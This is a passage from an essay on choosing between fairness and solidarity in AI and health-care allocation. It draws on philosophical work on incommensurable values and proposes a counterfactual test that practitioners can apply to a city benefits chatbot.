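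*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the second claim to AI. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. The paper argues that if Berlin is right, no numerical formula can represent human values completely, because there are no correct weights to put in it. This is a serious difficulty for a developer who wants to score every outcome on one scale, but it doesn't rule out justifying a choice between two particular ways of sharing out a budget.

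The third and strongest claim is that neither option is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. So the careers apparently aren't equally good.

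Raz's argument also applies to the clinic with 260 screening appointments, which could allocate them by risk of melanoma or give them first to people who rarely see a doctor. Someone might think neither plan is better, and still think so if the first plan had one more appointment.

### Other explanations of hard choices

Raz's argument does not prove that the options are incomparable, because one plan may be better without anyone knowing it. Broome thinks such cases are due to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does.

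Chang explains this by suggesting that the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. One can then imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang argues that no such small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

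The same argument applies to the clinic. Giving 260 appointments first to people who rarely see a doctor is clearly better than giving out a single appointment by risk. If adding one appointment at a time to the risk-based plan never makes the two plans incomparable, they are still comparable when both have 260. Some philosophers reject this argument because similar reasoning seems to lead to the false conclusion that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald.

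Chang also separates incomparable things from noncomparable ones, which it makes no sense to compare. The number four is neither more nor less tasty than an egg, because numbers can't have a taste. Rain and Mondays are closer to this case, since rain can be loud but a day of the week can't. Chang argues that no real choice is between noncomparable things, because both options must be capable of doing well or badly in the respect that matters. The clinic's plans meet this condition, since both can be good or bad uses of its appointments.

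### What trade-offs show

Many people care about both fairness and solidarity and will give up some of one for enough of the other. A clinic manager might move 20 appointments to low-risk people who rarely see a doctor, but refuse to move 200. This suggests that the manager can weigh the two principles against each other.

Public bodies make similar trade-offs. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, describes how NICE decided which treatments the National Health Service should fund. If a treatment was not cost-effective enough, NICE could still recommend it for other reasons, such as the severity of the disease or extra priority for disadvantaged groups. If its cost-effectiveness was even lower, those reasons had to be exceptionally strong.

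Members of the public do this too. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* (McCoy, Dellgren and Emanuel, 2025) discusses Israel's Health Parliament, in which six groups of citizens debated health policy. Five groups wanted to keep charging patients part of the cost of services. They accepted that the charges could stop poorer people from getting care, but thought the health system needed the money.

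In these cases people traded equity or priority for money or total health, not fairness for solidarity. But we can still learn something about how someone compares the two principles from how much money they would give up for each. If the clinic manager would spend at most 10,000 to keep appointments proportional to risk and at most 20,000 to stop anyone being left behind, they seem to care more about the second.

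The best reply on Brusseau's behalf is that people can make a trade-off they cannot justify. A manager who settled every conflict by rolling a die, with fairness winning on a one or a two, would favour solidarity about twice as often as fairness. That regular pattern would not show that any of the decisions was right. Chang uses the term "plumping" for selecting an option after the reasons have run out. Plumping differs from picking between two identical tins of soup, where the reasons are equally strong.

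In a related example, Raz says many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, and he doesn't think a person who accepts acts against reason. The sum that person accepts is therefore not a measure of what companionship is worth.

This reply shows that behaviour alone cannot prove that a trade-off is justified. But people also regard some trade-offs as mistakes. Two offers to the clinic show this:

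| | Cost to high-risk people | Gain for people who rarely see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | 1 of their 250 appointments | A weekly bus to the nearest doctor |
| Second offer | All 250 appointments | A second check-up soon after the first |

Most people would accept the first offer and refuse the second, and could explain why. If fairness and solidarity were completely incomparable, neither answer would have better support than the other. Chang points out that two abstract values may be incomparable even when particular examples of them can be compared. Even if equality and fairness are incomparable as parts of justice, the US Congress might be able to compare two policies that reflect them.

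Brusseau could object that these answers depend on how much people gain or lose, which is neither fairness nor solidarity. He might then say that the two principles do not contribute to any common value. Chang calls this irreducibility and distinguishes it from incomparability. Henry Sidgwick thought something similar about duty and self-interest, which he derived from different basic principles. Irreducibility may be the most defensible version of Brusseau's view, but people could still justify a decision by how much good it does.

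### If two plans really are incomparable

Suppose nobody can compare the clinic's two plans in any respect that matters. Whether the clinic can justify choosing one over the other then depends on what justification requires. Chang thinks it requires some comparison between the options, which supports Brusseau's conclusion in such cases. Raz and the economist Amartya Sen think an option is justified if no alternative is better. On their view, the clinic can justify either plan, but not a version of either that wastes appointments.

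Chang thinks the view that a choice can be justified merely because it falls outside the scope of practical reason gets its appeal from narrower systems of rules. The law, for example, does not regulate how often people brush their teeth, so brushing twice or three times a day is legal by default. But practical reason covers everything people do on purpose, so no choice can be justified this way.

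Raz and Sen's view has another problem. The clinic might start with 260 appointments allocated by risk, then switch to helping people who rarely see a doctor, even though reorganising cuts the number to 250. It might later switch back, which cuts the number to 240. Each time, the new plan may be no worse than the one it replaces, but the clinic ends up with its original plan and 20 fewer appointments.

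Broome answers that the clinic can change its mind if it disowns its earlier decision, but it cannot consistently endorse both decisions. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to stick with it.

According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang also thinks an AI system facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. That would keep the system from deciding arbitrarily, but the human would still need a reason to prefer one plan. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that AI development affects many people with different interests and unequal power. A manager's personal commitment to one principle may give patients who prefer the other no reason to accept it.

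### Ranking the principles

One alternative is to rank the principles, so that one always takes priority. James Griffin calls the strictest form of this "trumping", in which any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. A ranking is easy to apply, and outsiders can check whether the clinic has followed it.

If one principle always takes priority, a trivial gain under it can outweigh an enormous loss under the other. Suppose fairness comes first, and a donor offers the clinic 100 extra appointments for the low-risk group. The low-risk group would have 110 appointments instead of 10, and the high-risk group would keep its 250. The clinic would still have to refuse the offer because the new split would not match the risks.

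If solidarity came first, the clinic might have to turn down 1,000 extra appointments for high-risk people because those appointments would slightly delay care for someone worse off. The ranking would also need a justification, and Brusseau says nobody can give one.

### Weighing them case by case

A clinic that weighs the principles case by case could accept the donor's 100 appointments, and it could also accept the 1,000. But other people may be unable to tell why it made a decision. Badano takes this objection from Rawls, who argued that people often can't explain why their intuitions favour one balance of values over another. Custom and vested interests can then influence a decision without anyone noticing. Badano thinks the danger is especially great in health care, where drug companies lobby hard.

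For example, a committee might decide that "on balance" a hospital should spend its AI budget on images of lighter skin. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had weighed the risk of melanoma against the needs of badly served patients or simply done what the manufacturer wanted. Fixed limits like NICE's reduce this problem, but officials still have to judge how strong an exceptional reason must be.

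### Leaving the choice to a procedure

People who disagree about which principle should take priority may still agree on how to decide. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for legitimate decisions about the limits of health care. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, rely on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant, and be willing to revise their decisions in light of new evidence and arguments. Someone must also enforce these three conditions. Considerations of justice still limit what they can decide. For example, a decision must not be discriminatory.

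Pak-Hang Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* applies the conditions to algorithms. An algorithm normally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so choosing one favours some people's interests over others'. Wong considers this choice political, and developers would have to publish it and explain in plain language who gains and who loses. Wong wants people to exchange reasons. People who only vote never have to answer one another's objections, so Wong thinks it is not enough to let online participants vote on which personal details an algorithm may use.

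A procedure does not avoid disagreement about values. *The ethical canary* points out that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, and that deciding which reasons are relevant brings back the moral questions the procedure was meant to avoid. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health* likewise treats relevance as a substantive requirement, not a procedural one. At the clinic, someone would have to decide whether poor access to doctors is a relevant reason to give a low-risk person an appointment.

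Badano would replace the relevance condition with a requirement to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Wong takes this to mean that decision-makers should choose the option most acceptable to the people who find it hardest to accept, paying particular attention to the most vulnerable. This is close to solidarity as priority, so a supporter of proportional fairness could object that the procedure favours solidarity before deliberation begins.

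Public deliberation may also disappoint supporters of solidarity. A 2023 World Bank report recommended deliberation partly on the expectation that it would produce more equitable results, but McCoy and colleagues see no reason to assume this. They cite a three-day deliberation in Chile with 514 randomly selected people. Participants generally supported better access to care for people with rare diseases beforehand, but afterwards fewer than half agreed to raise payroll taxes to pay for it. They conclude that officials who want to put equity first should do so openly and use public engagement to find out what the public values.

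Someone must also decide who takes part, and Wong leaves open whether non-citizens should. This could affect the result. For example, if the question is whether an insurance scheme should share a foreign student's risks, current members might vote against it to keep their own premiums down.

*Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* argues that health systems need both a fair process and substantive criteria, including priority for the worse off. The clinic could use both by first ruling out any plan that discriminated or wasted appointments. If both original plans remained, patients and staff could hear the reasons for each and choose one under rules agreed beforehand. Those who preferred the other plan would then have a reason to accept the decision, even though nobody had shown their plan to be worse.

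## How can practitioners tell which principle they are acting on?

Practitioners can tell which principle they are acting on by imagining one fact of the case changed and checking whether their reason still holds. Suppose an engineer wants to improve a system for the people it serves worst, and she imagines that they hardly need it. If she would then drop the plan, she is probably acting on proportional fairness. If she would go ahead anyway, solidarity as priority is a better explanation.

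The procedure below extends this idea to five questions. It is new, but it draws on Brusseau's edge cases, Broome's account of claims and Rawls's difference principle. Nobody has yet tried it on a real project.

### What to write down first

Before changing any facts of a case, a team should write down its comparison group, its measure of need and its reason for the decision. Suppose a city's chatbot answers questions about benefits, such as child allowance and help with rent. It is less accurate for some groups of users than for others, and the city can afford to improve it for one group. People count as depending on the chatbot if they have no other practical way to get an answer, such as a nearby office or a relative who knows the rules. Each user asks one question a year.

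| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Users who depend on the chatbot | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Correct answers divided by dependence | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Users a year | 50,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Improvement the budget could buy | 2 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| Extra correct answers a year | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |

Under proportional fairness, the money goes to the group with the lowest ratio of service to need, which is Group B at 0.7. Group C gets worse answers, but so few of its members depend on them that its ratio is 1.25. Under solidarity as priority, the money goes to Group C, because only half the answers it receives are correct. If every user depended on the chatbot, the ratios would be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the money would go to Group C under both principles.

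A team that wanted as many correct answers as possible would choose Group A, which already gets the best service. The team might call this fair because every question counts equally, but its aim would be neither proportional fairness nor solidarity.

The ratios compare whole groups, and a different comparison group can change the result, as it did with melanoma. People who depend on the chatbot all have the same need. If it is as accurate for them as for the rest of their group, each has a 50% chance of a correct answer in Group C and a 70% chance in Group B. When the team compares only these people, fairness favours Group C too. A team that still prefers Group B has to explain why someone in Group C with no other source of advice should wait because others in Group C have one.

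Practitioners should state the reason for a decision in one sentence without the words "fairness" and "solidarity", because people use both loosely. An expert interviewed for *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) had seen teams use "fairness" for "almost anything that isn't about generating profit". One team later separated the different things it had meant by the word and could then work on each. "Group C gets the worst answers" and "Group C gets worse answers than people with the same need" are both usable reasons, but "We want an inclusive chatbot" is not, because it could mean either.

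### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows what each answer suggests about a team that wants to help the group a system serves worst.

| Question | Proportional fairness | Solidarity as priority | Solidarity as mutual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the group needed the service less? | The reason weakens | The reason holds | It depends what members expect of one another |
| What if the group were well off? | The reason holds if need is the same | The reason fails if "worst off" refers to people's whole lives | The reason holds if they share the bond |
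| What if it cost other people more? | The reason holds until they get less relative to their need | The reason holds until they become the worst off | The reason holds while they are willing to pay |
| What if the group were outside the community? | The reason holds if they are still in the comparison group | The reason holds | The reason fails |
| When should the effort stop? | When service matches need in every group | When nobody can make the worst off any better off | When members have overcome the problem they share |

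Everything else about the case has to stay the same. To make Group C well off, for example, the team could imagine well-paid families who have just moved to the city for work. They have a right to child allowance, and four in ten still have nobody else to ask. Giving them private advisers as well would lower their need and make the answer hard to interpret. If the team loses interest in these families even though their need is unchanged, it was probably thinking about poverty.

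A large enough loss can outweigh any principle, so a team's reason for giving up is a better guide to its principle than the point at which it gives up. Suppose the only way to raise Group C from 50% to 65% would lower Group A from 90% to 75%. Group C's ratio would rise to about 1.6 and Group A's would fall to 1.25, leaving Group A further behind, relative to need, than Group C had been. Proportional fairness therefore counts against the change, but solidarity as priority does not, because Group A would still get better answers than Group C. This holds even though the city would lose 7,500 correct answers a year to gain 300. Under mutual support, the team would want to know whether people in Group A were willing to accept the loss for Group C's sake.

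To move Group C outside the community, the team could imagine that its members live and pay taxes in the next town but can claim the city's child allowance because they work in the city. A bond between residents would then no longer be a reason to help them. Fairness would still be a reason if the team was comparing everyone with a right to the allowance, but not if it was comparing only residents. If the team decides whom to compare only after learning who would benefit, it hasn't tested its reason for helping.

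A team that asks when the effort should stop may find that it wants more than proportion. Even if the chatbot answered Group B correctly every time, the group's ratio would be 1, lower than the other two. The city could make the ratios equal only by making the chatbot worse for the others, lowering correct answers to 60% for Group A and 40% for Group C. A team that finds this absurd is not acting on comparative fairness alone. It may also think people have a claim to correct answers, which Hooker would count as part of fairness and Broome would not.

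### Mixed motives

People can have both reasons at once, which can make the tests misleading. Suppose every user depends on the chatbot, and Group C is also the poorest group. A manager wants to help Group C, and either its need for the chatbot or its poverty would be reason enough. If the team imagines that Group C needs the chatbot less, the manager still wants to help because its members are poor. If the team imagines that they are well off, the manager still wants to help because they need the answers. A team that looked at each test separately could conclude that neither reason matters. It would have to change both facts together to see that they do.

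When someone has more than one reason to support a group, weakening one reason may reduce their support without ending it. A manager who would spend 100,000 on Group C, but only 60,000 if its members needed the chatbot less, seems to care about need and something else. The figures do not measure the strength of each motive, because people might not spend what they say they would.

A team may also give a respectable reason for something it did to avoid a lawsuit. The tests can show which principle a stated reason fits, but not whether that reason led to the decision or was a good one. Colleagues are likely to influence one another's answers, so each person should write down their own before the team discusses them.

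### What Z-Inspection records

The experts who assessed Copenhagen's emergency software and the German skin cancer software used Z-Inspection, a method that already includes some of these precautions. The OECD's *Assessing the trustworthiness of the use of machine learning* (2023) divides the method into three phases: Set Up, Assess and Resolve. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) used it to assess a tool from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes.

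The experts and designers begin with scenarios that describe who would use the system, what they would expect from it and how it would work. They treat the designers' statements about the system as claims that need evidence. The experts then split into working groups, which in Seoul covered ethics and law, healthcare, and technology. To avoid influencing one another, the groups work separately at first, and each describes the problems it finds in its own words. Finally, the groups restate these problems using the EU expert group's four principles and its seven requirements, which are more detailed, and recommend changes to the design.

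A difference between fairness and solidarity is most likely to appear in the groups' own words. The Seoul tool was developed with Korean and Japanese data, and the medical group worried that it would work less well for other populations. Patients might benefit unequally, and the tool might mislead groups "already underserved by precision medicine". Unequal benefit concerns fairness, while special concern for people already underserved is closer to solidarity as priority. The group could separate the two by imagining that these other populations already had excellent preventive care.

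The translated version loses this difference, as it did in the Copenhagen assessment, because solidarity is not one of the principles or requirements.

Z-Inspection also records disagreements. In *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, the skin cancer experts list arguments and counterarguments with the viewpoint each came from. For instance, the dermatologists considered removing a mole a small harm, and the patient representative replied that only the patient could judge that. The experts advise designers to document such tensions and, if possible, resolve them later with a trade-off. The list shows who disagrees, but not what would change their minds. Another column could record a fact that would lead each person to drop their argument.

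Other guides focus on conflicts between aims. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) advises teams to work with users and other affected people to rank their aims before development, and to return to that ranking when aims conflict. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) requires developers who accept a risk because of such a conflict to justify their priorities. Neither approach helps much if a team has listed "fairness" as a single aim but uses the word for two things that conflict.

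### Rudschies's demands on designers

Rudschies offers a more direct way to bring solidarity into design. She draws three demands from it:

- An AI system must not violate human or fundamental rights.
- It must leave people free to pursue their own goals in life, and its designers must take account of everyone's needs and interests.
- It must distribute harms and benefits justly.

She suggests using human rights impact assessments to check the first demand. For the other two, designers would have to identify everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. In the city's case, that could include a landlord whose tenant misses a payment because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

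These demands make a useful checklist, but a team could meet all three for reasons of fairness alone.

Rudschies's explanation of the third demand goes beyond fairness, because she thinks better-off members of society should give up a benefit if it would place a heavier burden on more vulnerable people. Her example is a health system whose users' data is sold to private insurers, who then charge people with certain genes more. She thinks solidarity rules out this use of the data, although the premiums could be actuarially fair.

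### Asking the people affected

In participatory design, people who will use a system help decide how it should work. Rudschies thinks this can make engineers more aware of a connection with the people their work affects. She cites a study by Shilton in which engineers tested products on their own data, saw how much the data revealed about them, and decided to build in privacy. Participatory design can therefore change a team's reasons, so a team that has worked closely with users should answer the five questions again.

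Participation takes time and money, and it often leaves out people who are affected by the system but don't use it. A city that invited only current users of its chatbot would miss everyone who had given up on it. The people affected may also change if the system later serves another purpose.

Some projects involve no users. In the skin cancer assessment, three experts presented the patients' view, and no patient groups took part. One of Smith's interviewees said asking users about unreleased products was too risky for a company's reputation, and another said small user studies varied too much to support firm conclusions. Smith notes that companies' citizen panels usually cover a narrow set of choices and give members little chance to object to the system itself.

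People without technical training can produce precise fairness criteria if they have help. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training how they would judge the fairness of a system that rates borrowers. Participants first answered in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard measures and gave them a tool for adapting these or building new ones. The participants' criteria covered both the system's decisions and how it reached them. One measured how often the system gave a good rating to foreign workers who were good credit risks but had paid late in the past.

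*I think this is fair* (2025) examines how people without AI expertise choose between the standard measures of fairness. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision about a person to stay the same if a characteristic such as gender is changed. The five questions also involve changing a fact, but that fact concerns the reason behind a policy instead of one applicant.

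Participants in both studies were asked about fairness, not solidarity. Someone who wanted the system to help the poorest borrowers first would have had to express this as a fairness criterion, so the results can't show how many participants were thinking of solidarity.

### How teams choose their criteria

Many practitioners have only a loose idea of what fairness means in their work. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build AI software. Twelve defined fairness in terms of data quality, ten in terms of model behaviour, and four in terms of ethics and responsible practice.

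Some confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The city's chatbot would pass that test, because it answers about 87% of all questions correctly, even though it gets half of Group C's questions wrong.

Another practitioner tested a chatbot by giving it the same question from Christian and Muslim users, and called it fair if the results were equal. This test checks comparative fairness, so equally bad answers would pass. It also doesn't measure how much either group needs the answers.

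According to Luo and colleagues, teams often choose a measure based on legal requirements or their organisation's usual practice. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. Most of their measures were "intuition-based", as one of them put it, and they had no standard procedure for deciding between groups of users. The interviews took place in 2022, so practice at those companies may have changed.

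*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025) reports similar pressures, based on interviews with 21 experts in universities and industry. The three main constraints were competing interests, a lack of power or access to what the work required, and the need to win support from managers. These led people to settle for satisfactory results instead of ideal ones. In Smith's longer account of the interviews, some experts described choosing measures simple enough to explain to managers, or following definitions set by people above them.

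Some teams made a system as fair as they could without letting its performance drop by more than a fixed amount. Such a limit shows how much performance a company will give up, but the company could apply the same limit whether its engineers were acting on fairness or solidarity.

Smith also studied Kiva, an online lending platform. Showing riskier loans first would help borrowers in unstable regions, but lenders would lose money more often. Showing safer loans first would protect lenders but push those borrowers further down the list. Smith treats these as competing ideas of fairness, but showing riskier loans first could also be solidarity as priority. Kiva's staff could find out which principle they are acting on by asking whether they would still show those loans first if the borrowers were well off.

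One of Smith's experts suggested asking how a measure could improve without bringing a team closer to its goal. For example, if the city measured success by the gap between Groups A and C, levelling down would count as progress. A team that doesn't consider this progress should choose a different measure.

### When the distinction matters

A team can ignore the distinction between fairness and solidarity when every reason it might have leads to the same decision. The city could improve the chatbot's answers for Group C without naming a principle if all the chatbot's users depended on it, Group C was the poorest and the improvement cost little. The same was true of adding languages in Copenhagen, as long as the only choice was whom to help first. Nine of the 11 practitioners Yan and colleagues interviewed spent about 5% of their working time on reducing bias, and they could put that time to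 better use than naming a principle that wouldn't change the decision.

Recording the reason is useful if needs or budgets may change. Suppose the city improves Group B's answers to 80%, and a year later an advice office opens in the neighbourhood where most of its members live. Only half the group now depends on the chatbot, so its ratio rises to 1.6, higher than that of either other group. Fairness would now mean putting Group C first. But a new team that knew only that its predecessors had put Group B first "for fairness" might keep improving Group B's answers.

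While the city can afford to improve the chatbot for both Group B and Group C, nobody needs to know which principle the plan rests on. If a budget cut leaves enough money for only one group, the team has to choose, and people who supported the plan for different reasons may disagree.

Teams often lack such records. In Boufaied and colleagues' study, 10 of the 26 practitioners said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and some relied on what people said in meetings. One practitioner Yan and colleagues interviewed could find coworkers' code and comments, but not enough context to know whether to reuse their work.

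The city's record could be this short: "We compared all the chatbot's users by group. We defined need as having no other way to get an answer. We put Group B first because all its members depend on the chatbot. We will reconsider if an advice office opens nearby."
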